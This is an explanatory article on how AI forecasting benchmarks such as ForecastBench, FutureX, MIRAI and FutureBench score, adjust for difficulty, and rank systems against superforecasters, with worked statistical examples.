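
| Quantiles | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 94, 98, 104 | 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 80, 98, 120 | 2.0 + 1.0 + 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 97, 98, 99 | 0.3 + 1.0 + 0.9 | 2.2 |

All three forecasters give the same middle value, so they would get the same score under FutureX. The pinball loss penalises the second forecaster for a range that is far too wide, and the third for a narrow range that misses the outcome.

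The Forecasting Research Institute planned to introduce quantile questions in autumn 2026, but it is unclear whether they have begun. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, published in November, reports only ordinary Brier scores for ForecastBench, covering 229 questions that had resolved by 16 September.

Scores on the new questions will also be hard to combine with scores on yes-or-no questions, because a pinball loss is in the units of the quantity, such as dollars or numbers of riots, and can't simply be averaged with a Brier score. FutureSearch avoids this problem in the third edition of Bench to the Future by using the ranked probability score for numeric questions. This score turns a forecast of a number into a series of yes-or-no forecasts, such as whether the value will exceed 95, 100 or 105, and applies the Brier score to each. If a forecaster gives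 these events 90%, 60% and 20% and the outcome is 102, the scores are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.07. The ranked probability score is on the same scale as the Brier score, so FutureSearch can pool 371 numeric questions with 2,015 yes-or-no questions in one ranking.

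## Forecast horizons and linked questions

A score also depends on how far ahead the system had to forecast. Three designs are called multi-horizon forecasting, and they measure different things.

| Design | What stays the same | What changes | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several dates at once | Day of the forecast, available information | Date in the question | ForecastBench, dataset questions |
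| Earlier cutoff | Event | Date on which the information ends | MIRAI |
| Repeated forecasts | Event | Available news, and the system's memory of its earlier attempts | FutureSim and the Milkyway study, but none of the four benchmarks' main scores |

### Eight dates for one question

For each dataset question in ForecastBench, a system gives separate probabilities for dates 7, 30, 90, 180, 365, 1,095, 1,825 and 3,650 days after the forecast is due. A market question gets a single forecast, so its horizon is the time until the market resolves.

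The first round was due on 21 July 2024, so five of its eight resolution dates have passed. The three-year answers come due in July 2027 and the ten-year answers in July 2034. Karger and colleagues based their first results on the four shortest horizons, with 422 superforecaster answers to dataset questions. Dominus counted 521 in August 2026, an increase of about what the one-year date would add. Good Judgment complained in April that the resolved questions lean towards the shortest horizons. This is clearest for new systems, which can enter the main leaderboard after 50 days, when only their 7-day and 30-day answers to dataset questions have come due.

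Karger and colleagues pool the horizons in their main results, so readers can't see how accuracy changes with how far ahead the forecast is. A simple breakdown by horizon could also mislead, because a later date can make a question easier. For example, whether Abbeville will be warmer a week after the due date of 21 July than on the due date itself is close to a coin flip. After 180 days it is 17 January, and almost anyone can say no with near certainty. After a year it is July again, and the question is as hard as before. By contrast, the holder of a swimming record is nearly certain for next week and doubtful for ten years ahead.

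Human forecasts have a similar complication. niplav analysed forecasts from Metaculus and from PredictionBook, a site where people record their own predictions, and found that forecasts made long before resolution were generally less accurate than later ones. Questions that stayed open longer received slightly more accurate forecasts on average, but this relationship was very weak, and the Metaculus correlation of −0.01 could easily be due to chance. Even so, comparing short questions with long ones may not reveal how distance from resolution affects accuracy, because people ask different things about next week and next year.

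### One event seen from further back

MIRAI avoids this problem by keeping the event fixed. Ye and colleagues took the same queries about November 2023 and ended the agent's database 1, 7, 30 or 90 days before the event. Forecasts got worse as the gap grew, with lower F1 and higher Kullback–Leibler divergence. The questions and correct answers were identical each time, so they can't explain the decline.

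Ye and colleagues attribute the drop in performance at longer horizons to the loss of recent information, such as experts' analysis of current events, which gives a strong signal a day or a week ahead. They conclude that benchmarks should concentrate on horizons of 30 or 90 days, where a system has to anticipate a change in the trend.

The loss of recent news is probably the main cause, but the agents also had less information overall. The database starts on 1 January 2023, so for an event on 15 November, a 90-day gap means the records end on 17 August, which removes more than a quarter of the period covered. An agent that relies on how often one country has accused another then has fewer records to count. Extending the database back for the longer horizons would separate the two effects.

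### Why FutureX stays within a week

FutureX's questions resolve one to seven days after the forecast. Zeng and colleagues chose this window as a compromise between the number of events and the waiting time, and they give two other reasons for it. Outcomes a week away are less obvious than tomorrow's, which makes the task harder, and the window is closer to real use, where people need judgments about more than the next day. FutureX still used this window a year later, when the questions in its online file had end dates from 19 to 25 August 2026. They included one about the quarterly revenue of the electronics company Keysight and one about whether the pole vaulter Armand Duplantis would clear 6.20 metres.

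Zeng and colleagues treat forecasting a week ahead as a challenge, while Ye and colleagues consider it too easy to be very informative. Both can be right, since most of FutureX's difficulty comes from volatile quantities and open-ended answers. But a high score on FutureX is weak evidence that a system can foresee a change that takes three months to develop.

FutureBench set a one-week limit only on its news questions, so its accuracy figures combine questions about events days away with a few about the end of the year.

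### Eight answers, less than eight pieces of evidence

Asking about several dates produces a lot of data with little extra work. According to ForecastBench (2025), a presentation by the benchmark's team, one of the original rounds of 1,000 questions required about 11,250 forecasts from each model. But forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together. For example, a system might give low probabilities of a rise in a company's share price for all eight dates. If another company then announces a generous takeover bid, the price jumps and the forecasts for the next several months are all wrong for the same reason.

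Statisticians estimate how much information such data contain with the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of forecasts, m is the number per question, and ρ is the correlation between the errors on one question. The superforecasters' 422 answers came from about 110 questions, with up to four dates each. If ρ were 0.5, they would be worth 422 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 169 independent answers. A standard error calculated as if all 422 were independent would be more than a third too small. The usual remedy is to resample whole questions, with all their dates, when estimating the uncertainty.

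Even that doesn't remove every link between questions. A stock market slump affects all the share price questions in a round, and a warm autumn affects all the temperature questions in a region. A new round two weeks later adds more independent evidence than four more dates for the old questions would.

### The probability of two events together

Half of the questions in ForecastBench's original rounds were combination questions. Karger and colleagues paired two questions from the same source and asked for the probability of each outcome: both events happen, only the first, only the second, or neither. A pair of market questions needed four forecasts, and a pair of dataset questions needed 32, four for each of the eight dates.

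Linked questions test whether a system understands how events are related. Karger and colleagues give the example of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reaching a record high and Spain winning the next men's World Cup. These events are probably independent, so the probability of both is the product of their probabilities. A record high and an American recession are strongly related, so multiplying their probabilities would give the wrong answer.

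Suppose a forecaster gives a record a 60% chance and a recession a 30% chance. If x is the chance of both, the other three probabilities follow:

- record without recession: 0.60 − x
- recession without record: 0.30 − x
- neither: 0.10 + x

Multiplying the probabilities gives x = 0.18. If the true value is 0.05, because stock markets rarely reach records in a recession, all four forecasts are off by 0.13. This error raises the expected Brier score by 0.13² = 0.017 (lower is better).

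In this example, the four forecasts add only one new number, x, because the system had already forecast each event separately in the same round. The 32 forecasts for a pair of dataset questions therefore add only eight new numbers.

In 2024, the models did badly on combination questions. When these were included, the best model, GPT-4o, had a Brier score of 0.130, compared with 0.096 for the general public and 0.076 for superforecasters. The gap between superforecasters and the best model was 0.054, about twice the 0.026 on single questions.

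People did not answer the combination questions. Karger and colleagues calculated the human scores by multiplying each group's forecasts for the single questions, as if the events were independent. They argue that this understates human accuracy, because people could have accounted for connections between the events. But it also helped people by doing the arithmetic for them without error, whereas the models had to produce four sensible probabilities themselves. Applying the same multiplication to the models' single forecasts would show how much of the gap between models and people came from poor forecasting and how much from poor arithmetic.

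For many pairs, multiplying the two probabilities gives nearly the right answer. If two shares each have a 50% chance of rising and their returns have a correlation of 0.3, the chance that both rise is about 30%, compared with the 25% that multiplication gives. Ignoring the correlation adds only about 0.002 to the expected Brier score. The original combination questions therefore probably tested consistency more than knowledge of how events affect one another.

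ForecastBench seems to have dropped linked questions. Dominus describes current rounds as having 500 questions, with one forecast for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question. That format doesn't include the sets of four or 32 forecasts that linked questions required.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

Newer models still make forecasts that contradict each other. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give the example of an election, where a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote can't be lower than their chance of winning by at least 5%. A system that answers each question separately often breaks this rule, and people making decisions then don't know which forecast to believe.

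A team at Bridgewater and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took questions from ForecastBench and had Claude Opus 4.7 write related ones. Some asked about the opposite of the original event, some asked about alternative outcomes, and some were broader or narrower. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, as must those of a complete list of alternatives, and a broader event can't be less likely than a narrower one. GPT-5.1, with a search tool, answered every question separately. The team then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read each group of related questions, along with GPT-5.1's probabilities and reasoning, and revise the forecasts.

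The method was tested on 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026. GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.152 for its original forecasts and 0.138 for the revised ones. The table compares the method with three simpler ones. A "broken ordering" is a case where the narrower event has the higher probability.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in broken orderings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
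| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −53% |
| Smallest adjustment that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

Consistent forecasts can therefore be less accurate than contradictory ones, and the arithmetic adjustment helps little. Suppose a system gives an event 70% and its opposite 50%. Lowering both by 10 points makes them consistent, at 60% and 40%. The total of the two Brier scores improves either way, falling from 0.34 to 0.32 if the event happens and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it doesn't. But ForecastBench contains only one of the two questions. The score for the original question gets worse if the event happens, from 0.09 to 0.16, and better if it doesn't, from 0.49 to 0.36. Whether the adjustment helps depends on which of the two forecasts was less accurate, which can't be determined by arithmetic.

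When Yuan and colleagues removed the reasoning and gave the trained model only the questions and probabilities, the improvement shrank to 2.7%. GPT-5.1's reasoning on one question presumably included evidence it had missed on another, which the trained model could then use. However, averaging ten runs achieved about 70% of the full improvement without considering consistency, so much of the benefit of asking related questions may come from asking more than once.

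### Asking again before the event

Professional forecasters revise their forecasts when the news changes. Good Judgment criticises ForecastBench for not measuring such revisions, and Dominus's list of the changes announced for autumn 2026 doesn't include a way to measure them. Each of the four benchmarks scores one forecast per question and date.

FutureSim, which replays three months of news, lets agents revise their forecasts every day. Goel and colleagues found that accuracy rose over time for all the models, but some had to be prompted to revise. In early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models made forecasts on the first day and then only moved the calendar forward. With additional prompting, DeepSeek V4 Pro revised almost every forecast and improved substantially. GLM 5.1 made the fewest revisions and did poorly.

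An agent's forecast can improve because new information has appeared, because another attempt corrects a mistake, or because the agent has learned from earlier attempts. Wei and colleagues tried to separate these causes in their study of Milkyway. Agents answered the same FutureWorld questions each day from four days before resolution to one day before, with at most 50 tool calls per attempt. One version kept no memory of earlier attempts, another kept free-form notes, and the third, Milkyway's own, kept short structured notes about which factors to follow, how to find and check evidence, and when to remain uncertain. These notes could not contain predicted answers. The table shows how many points each version gained over the three days, on a scale of 0 to 100.

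| Model and date | Questions | No memory | Free-form notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 5 May 2026 | 35 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.4, 6 May 2026 | 28 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 6 May 2026 | 28 | 3.7 | not run | 13.0 |
| GLM-5.1, 6 May 2026 | 28 | 4.5 | not run | 15.5 |

Repeating the forecast without memory, but with fresh news and another attempt, added 0.9 to 7.8 points. Structured notes added a further 9 to 13 points. The agents could first use notes two days before resolution, and the scores separated only then, which supports the notes as the cause of the difference.

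The samples are small, though. GPT-5.4's gain without memory was 0.9 points on one day's questions and 7.8 on the next day's, a difference that is probably mostly luck. The three tests dated 6 May also seem to use the same 28 questions, so they are not independent. The benefit of structured notes appeared every time, so it looks real, but its size is uncertain.

Milkyway's notes helped it improve its forecast on the question about migration into Hebei, where the correct figure was 4.48. It first answered 35.20, using the wrong statistic. It then recorded in its notes that it should wait for a figure that measured the right thing, and later where to look for one. Its next three answers were 5.46, 5.23 and 5.24. The version with free-form notes answered between 27.10 and 28.10 all four times. Goel and colleagues saw similar behaviour in FutureSim, where agents began to treat their own old notes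 as established facts and became overconfident.

In this case, most of the improvement came from finding the right web page and little from new events. Repeated forecasting may help today's agents largely because it gives them another chance to search properly. If so, agents that search better would gain less from it.

Repeated forecasts also make systems harder to compare. Milkyway visited each question three times, and Wei and colleagues scored only the last answer. On FutureWorld it scored 69.05, against 66.27 for MiroFlow, an agent that answers each question once. If MiroFlow answered earlier than Milkyway's last visit, part of Milkyway's 2.8-point lead comes from forecasting at a shorter horizon.

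## Ranking systems when the questions keep changing

Suppose system A enters a live benchmark in spring and gets an average Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better), while system B enters in autumn and gets 0.17. A reference forecaster who answered both sets of questions scored 0.10 in spring and 0.20 in autumn. A beat the reference by 0.01 and B by 0.03, so B looks like the better forecaster once question difficulty is taken into account.

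*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* reports the FutureX scores of nine systems for three weeks of September 2026. All nine scored roughly 10 to 23 points out of 100 lower in the second week than in the first, then scored higher again in the third. The systems can hardly have got worse and recovered within two weeks, so the difficulty of the questions must have changed.

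### ForecastBench's correction for difficulty

ForecastBench first ranked systems by their ordinary Brier scores, which was fair while everyone answered the same questions. In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues introduced a difficulty-adjusted score. For dataset questions, they use what statisticians call a two-way fixed effects model, which splits each score into three parts:

score = forecaster effect + question effect + chance

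A program finds the effects that best fit all the recorded scores, then subtracts the question effect from each score. This makes it possible to compare systems that never answered the same question.

| Forecaster | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.10 | no forecast |
| Y | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Z | no forecast | 0.22 |

Only Y answered both questions, and its scores suggest that question 2 is harder by 0.10. Z's 0.22 on question 2 is therefore equivalent to about 0.12 on question 1, which ranks Z behind X and ahead of Y. Raw averages would have ranked Z last.

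The comparison of X with Z depends entirely on Y. If Y was unlucky on question 2, the question looks harder than it was and Z gets too much credit. ForecastBench's chains are longer and include many more forecasters, but they have the same weakness. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the questions that superforecasters answered in July 2024, so the two are compared only through other models. Good Judgment has also raised this point.

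The difficulty estimate also excludes models more than a year past their training cutoff, according to Dominus. This is probably because a model's information becomes more outdated over time, so its worsening scores would make new questions look harder than they are.

On the tournament board, a market question's difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due, so market questions don't need a chain. If the price was 80% and the event didn't happen, the difficulty is 0.64. A forecaster who said 70% scores 0.49, and subtracting the difficulty gives an adjusted score of −0.15. If the event did happen, the difficulty is 0.04, the forecaster scores 0.09, and the adjusted score is +0.05. An average adjusted score of zero means that the forecaster did as well as the market.

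This makes the difficulty of a resolved market question permanent. Dominus compared the published files for five days in August 2026 and found that none of the 2,987 market difficulties had changed on the tournament board, while all of them had changed on the baseline board. The baseline board uses the fixed effects model for market questions too, so each new result slightly alters the fit.

Both methods assume that a hard question adds the same amount to everyone's score. Dominus tested this on 423,396 market forecasts and found that when the market's Brier score rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067. If that rate held for the two rounds in the opening example, A's 0.09 in spring would correspond to 0.157 in autumn, and A would rank ahead of B, which scored 0.17. B stays ahead only if forecasters' scores rise by more than 80% of the increase in difficulty.

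The bias seems to be smaller for strong forecasters, whose results relative to the market depend less on how uncertain the market is. The correction is therefore probably more reliable near the top of the leaderboard than for the average entry.

Correcting for question difficulty, even imperfectly, is much better than not correcting for it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested several ranking methods on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. Dominus reports that the difficulty-adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. Metaculus's Peer Score, which compares forecasters with others on the same question, reached 0.81.

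### The Brier Index

ForecastBench averages scores on dataset and market questions separately, then weights the two averages equally. By August 2026, the superforecasters had 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved answers to dataset questions. Each of their market answers therefore counted about nine times as much as a dataset answer, and a few surprising market outcomes could move the overall score noticeably.

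The leaderboard then converts the result to a more readable scale. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

A forecaster who is always certain of the wrong outcome scores 0%, and a Brier score of 0.103 converts to an index of 67.9%. A forecaster who always gave a 67.9% probability to events that happened and 32.1% to events that didn't would get the same index.

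The index differs from the percentage of correct answers. A forecaster who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time, but has an index of only 51%.

The square root also stretches the upper end of the scale. Improving a Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24 adds 1.0 points to the index, while improving it from 0.05 to 0.04 adds 2.4. Steady progress in Brier scores therefore looks like accelerating progress on the index. With the same forecasts, fitting a straight line to the index instead of the Brier score moved the team's projected date for models to match superforecasters from March to May 2027.

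Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. They corrected this in March 2026 after two readers objected. On a single question, a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects an index of 58 from reporting 70%, and 70 from reporting 100%. This incentive to exaggerate nearly disappears over many questions. In the team's example with ten independent questions, the best forecast is already very close to the honest one, and ForecastBench uses hundreds.

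A more practical problem is that the index changes over time. Adjusted scores can be negative, so ForecastBench adds a constant before taking the square root. For market questions, the constant is the average difficulty of all resolved market questions, which Dominus puts at 0.077 in August 2026. The constant had risen by 37% since April because the market did worse on the questions that resolved in between. The table applies the April and August constants to the opening example, treating the reference forecaster as the market.

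| System | Adjusted score | Index with April's constant | Index with August's constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.01 | 78.6 | 74.1 |
| B | −0.03 | 83.9 | 78.3 |

Both systems lose several points without making a new forecast, and the gap between them shrinks from 5.3 to 4.2 points. The superforecasters' market index also fell, from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, while their adjusted score stayed the same. An index from April therefore can't be compared with one from August. Adjusted scores on market questions don't have this problem.

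Indices from the same day are also uncertain. Dominus measured this with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples a forecaster's questions at random and records how much the average varies. For the superforecasters' 57 market questions, the 95% interval for the adjusted score runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016. With August's constant, that gives an index between 72.6 and 79.6.

### The 50-day wait and missing answers

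ForecastBench lists a model only after a 50-day wait, so GPT-5, which first took part on 31 August 2025, was not due to be listed until 20 October. Bastani and colleagues chose this period because they found that a reliable estimate needed about 50 days of results.

The rankings are reliable only to a degree. Dominus describes the stability analysis behind the rule. Rankings on market questions levelled off at a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9, and about 70% of the top quarter of systems stayed in the top quarter. Some change in rank after a model's debut is therefore normal and needn't mean that the model has changed.

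Researchers who calculate their own scores can compare models sooner than ForecastBench does. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* reports a Brier score of 0.151 on ForecastBench for its model DeepForecaster-PPO, better than Kimi K2.6's 0.175, based on 229 questions that had resolved within about two and a half weeks. All the systems answered the same questions, so differences in question difficulty don't distort the comparison, but by ForecastBench's standard it was too early to say which model was better.

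The rules for missing answers have become stricter since the benchmark began, when a missing market forecast received the crowd price. By August 2026, according to Dominus, a model had to answer at least 95% of the questions to be listed, and each missing answer counted as a forecast of 50%. A system that averages 0.10 on the questions it answers and skips one in twenty would score 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.1075. The extra 0.0075 is enough to drop a system several places in a close ranking, so systems no longer benefit from skipping questions.

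### FutureX's weekly rounds in 2026

FutureX doesn't adjust for difficulty within a round. Each weekly board ranks systems by the weighted average of their scores on that week's events across four difficulty levels. These averages can be compared within a week but not between weeks, as *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* shows. The paper's Shanghai team entered its system, FutureGPTv1, in four consecutive rounds. The table compares it with two other strong entries, MiroFlow from MiroMind and Super Agent from the software company H2O.ai, and gives each system's place on the full board in brackets.

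| Round (2026) | Events | FutureGPTv1 | MiroFlow | H2O Super Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, week 3 | 56 | 51.67 (4th) | 51.63 (6th) | 55.22 (2nd) |
| April, week 4 | 48 | 47.42 (2nd) | 50.59 (1st) | 46.06 (4th) |
| May, week 1 | 48 | 26.40 (1st) | 23.11 (10th) | 23.27 (7th) |
| May, week 2 | 56 | 46.36 (6th) | not listed | 46.57 (5th) |

FutureGPTv1 won the week in which it had by far its lowest score. When the team looked on 24 May, every listed system had zero on Levels 3 and 4 for that week, probably because FutureX had not yet scored those levels. The other two levels were worth at most 30 points together, so comparing scores across weeks would have made the winner look half as good as before.

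Leaderboard ranks can exaggerate tiny differences in score. In the third week of April, FutureGPTv1 and MiroFlow were two places apart, but their scores differed by only 0.04 points.

The September rounds had slightly more events, but still far fewer than the roughly 500 a week in 2025. The table gives the overall scores of the nine systems the Shanghai group compared, with their averages over the three weeks.

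| System | Week 1, 74 events | Week 2, 68 events | Week 3, 63 events | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 58.75 | **47.02** | 53.24 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.80 | 40.58 | **59.08** | 51.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | **60.19** | 37.62 | 55.30 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50.68 | 40.95 | 51.87 | 47.8 |
| DeepForecaster-GRPO | 50.30 | 39.80 | 52.12 | 47.4 |
| DeepForecaster-PPO | 52.83 | 37.19 | 49.48 | 46.5 |
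| GPT-5.5 | 56.52 | 35.97 | 46.49 | 46.3 |
| DeepForecaster before reinforcement learning | 52.19 | 37.46 | 45.09 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3.6 | 42.15 | 30.66 | 39.37 | 37.4 |

Each of the three weeks had a different leader. Kimi K2.6's winning score in the second week would have beaten only Qwen3.6 in the first. Qwen3.6 came last every week, so rounds of this size can be enough to identify a clearly weaker system, but not to rank the strongest ones.

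The ranking also depends on which levels are included. The Shanghai group's main comparison uses only Levels 1 and 2, on the grounds that its work is about forecasting probabilities. DeepForecaster-GRPO ranks second on both of those levels but fifth over all four.

### How much about 70 events can show

The Level 1 scores in the first two September weeks are all multiples of one nineteenth, so that level probably had 19 questions. One more correct answer adds about 5 points to the Level 1 score and half a point to the overall score. If Level 4 had about 18 questions, one of them could change the overall score by up to 2.2 points. GLM-5.2 led Kimi K2.6 by only 1.4 points in the first week, so one share price or export figure could have decided which model ranked higher.

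A rough calculation gives the size of the noise. Suppose a round has 18 questions at each level, and the marks on single questions have a standard deviation of 40 points, as they would on all-or-nothing questions that a system gets right 80% of the time. The standard error of the overall score is then

40 × √((0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.4²) / 18) = 5.2 points

The 95% interval is therefore about 10 points either way. The unequal weights widen it slightly, because these 72 questions are only as informative as 60 equally weighted ones.

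The difference between two systems can be less noisy than this suggests, because the same surprises affect both. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is also about 5.2 points. The September results fit this estimate. Kimi K2.6 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by 4.0 points in the first week and 6.4 in the second, then lost by 5.8 in the third.

Distinguishing two systems whose true scores are 3 points apart requires a standard error of about 1.5 points. That takes about 850 events, or twelve rounds of the 2026 size. At the 2025 rate of 500 events a week, collecting them would have taken less than two weeks.

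Zeng and colleagues also relied on the larger number of events when they decided, based on a simulation, to accept missing predictions. In theory, going from 500 events to 400 raises the standard error by only 12%, but going to 70 multiplies it by 2.7, even if no answers are missing. They expected the noise to shrink as the benchmark accumulated events, which can still happen if scores are pooled over many weeks, but not on a weekly leaderboard.

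### The eight-week ranking

FutureX pools weeks in its overall leaderboard, which uses a Bradley–Terry model. The model gives each system a strength s and assumes that system i beats system j with probability

sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A system with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 three times out of four. The ranking uses the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely. Two systems are compared on the same week's events, so a hard week doesn't count against either of them. The model can also rank systems that were never compared directly, if both have been compared with the same opponents.

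FutureX recalculates the ranking every week from the latest eight weeks and requires a system to have taken part in at least three of them. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* shows the board as it stood on 17 June 2026. Five of the nine systems listed there were:

| Place | System | Average score | Bradley–Terry rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FutureGPTv1 | 44.66 | 4.61 |
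| 2 | H2O Super Agent | 49.99 | 2.40 |
| 3 | MiroFlow | 47.05 | 2.27 |
| 4 | bulibuli | 42.89 | 0.44 |
| 6 | MiroCorgi | 45.60 | 0.07 |

FutureGPTv1 ranked first, although its average score was lower than those of three of the other four systems. This can happen because the average depends on which weeks a system entered. Taking part in the first week of May, when the top score was 26.40, lowered a system's average compared with skipping it, even if the system won that week.

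If the ratings are strengths, FutureGPTv1 should beat the H2O system about 66% of the time. Some rankings publish the logarithm of the strength instead, which would make it 90%. The ratings are more likely to be strengths, because all of them are zero or higher and several are close to zero. Both percentages look high for two systems that each won two of their four meetings in April and May, though the ratings also cover other weeks and opponents.

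The Bradley–Terry model ignores the size of a win. If FutureX treats each week as one match, FutureGPTv1's lead of 0.04 points over MiroFlow in April counted as much as a lead of 20 would have. Ignoring margins limits the effect of weeks with unusual scores, but it also discards information, which matters more when there are at most eight weeks of results.

Uneven participation can also make rankings less reliable. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test of several rating methods on people's votes between pairs of AI models. Bradley–Terry rankings could be accurate, but only when every model had taken part in a similar number of comparisons. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, gave more consistent results when the numbers were uneven. The same problem applies to FutureX, where one system's rating may be based on eight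 weeks and the next system's on three. Requiring more weeks would help, but would keep new systems off the leaderboard for longer.

### Fixed questions and repeated runs

MIRAI needs none of these corrections because its questions never change. Ye and colleagues could compare plain averages, and they dealt with noise by running the same system several times. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores had a standard deviation of 3.7 points between runs, so its average over five runs has a standard error of about 1.7.

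MIRAI's five repeated runs measure how much a system's own answers vary, but not how its score would change with a different set of events. All of the events come from a single month, so a system that happens to be good at predicting the diplomacy of November 2023 would do well in every run. GPT-4o's lead of 2.6 points over GPT-4 Turbo, on only 100 queries, is also within the variation between runs.

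FutureBench changed its questions but ranked systems by their percentage of correct answers, which is fair only if they all answered the same questions. It also had only 42 questions by Zeng and colleagues' count, so a system that gets 65% right has a standard error of 7.4 percentage points. If two systems' results have a correlation of 0.5, one has to lead by about 15 points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Running the agents again would not have reduced this error much, because it comes mostly from the small number of questions.

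## Comparisons with human forecasters and market prices

Comparing AI systems with human forecasters or betting market prices can help show whether the top system on a leaderboard forecasts well, which its rank alone does not show. ForecastBench and FutureX both include forecasts by people. Together AI compared the systems on FutureBench only with one another. Ye and colleagues did the same with MIRAI's agents, so nobody knows whether an experienced diplomat would score above or below GPT-4o's 32.6 on that benchmark.

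### The 2024 human study

In July 2024 Karger and colleagues gave 200 questions from ForecastBench's first round to 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters. They left out the combination questions because expert forecasters are expensive.

ForecastBench fixed its questions ten days before the forecasts were due, which left time to survey human forecasters. Teams with AI systems got the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, but the deadline was the same for everyone, so people and machines could draw on much the same news. The human forecasters also saw the crowd price on market questions, and Dominus found superforecasters using it. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

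Several people answered each question, and Karger and colleagues scored the median of their forecasts.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 0.096 |
| Public, median | 0.121 |
| Best model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the crowd price) | 0.122 |

The superforecasters' lead over the best model was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). If their probabilities had been exactly right, a gap of 0.026 would mean that the model's forecasts were typically off by √0.026, or about 16 percentage points. The model only matched people with little or no forecasting experience. Even this comparison may overstate the model's ability, because 0.122 was the best result from 17 models and several set-ups, and the best of many results is usually partly due to luck.

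### From a clear gap to a near tie

By October 2025 the gap was smaller. Bastani and colleagues put the superforecasters at 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, at 0.101. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts since 2024, but their score changed because more of their questions had resolved and the leaderboard now corrected for question difficulty. The public's median forecast, which had ranked second a year earlier, was now 22nd.

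The superforecasters' error was 68% lower than that of answering 50% every time, and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131, so the best models had improved by 0.030 in about two years and needed another 0.020 to match the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues fitted a straight line to the leading models' scores and projected that models would match them in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The statistician Nate Silver had recently predicted that this would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had predicted one or two.

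Separate projections had models matching the superforecasters in June 2026 on dataset questions and in March 2026 on market questions, both earlier than the overall date. This is probably because different models led on the two types, o3 on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions, while matching the superforecasters overall takes one system that is good at both.

In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

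AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and Cassi AI's system passed them on market questions on 29 June. On 16 July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity with the superforecasters. The superforecasters still had the best overall score, so the Institute tested whether the remaining gaps could be due to chance. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two forecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind, all well above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

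Parity came early partly because the 2025 trend line followed single models with plain prompts, while Cassi's system searches for news and combines several models.

The table compares the leading AI system with the superforecasters at each stage. Index values from different dates can't be compared because the scale shifts as questions resolve.

| Date | Measure | Superforecasters | Best AI system |
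|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Brier score, 200 questions | 0.096 | 0.122 |
| October 2025 | Adjusted Brier score, all questions | 0.081 | 0.101 |
| April 2026 | Brier Index, market questions (higher is better) | 80.3 | 75.8 |
| August 2026 | Brier Index, market questions (higher is better) | 75.6 | 76.6 |

The August figures are from Dominus. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. When Alexander wrote on 19 November that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans, his evidence from ForecastBench was still the July announcement.

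### How strong the evidence for parity is

A small or noisy sample can produce a high p-value even when one forecaster is better than the other. Dominus's intervals for market questions imply a standard error of about 0.009 for both the superforecasters' score and Cassi's. They answered different questions, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.009² + 0.009²), or about 0.013. If the true gap on market questions were 0.02, as large as GPT-4.5's overall deficit in 2025, a one-sided test at the 5% level would miss it about half the time.

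The overall score also includes several hundred answers to dataset questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute's own tests were probably more sensitive than that. A stronger case for parity would require choosing in advance a gap too small to matter, such as 0.01, and then showing that the data rule out anything larger. The Institute was fairly careful about this in its announcement, writing that many of the intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than a lead for AI.

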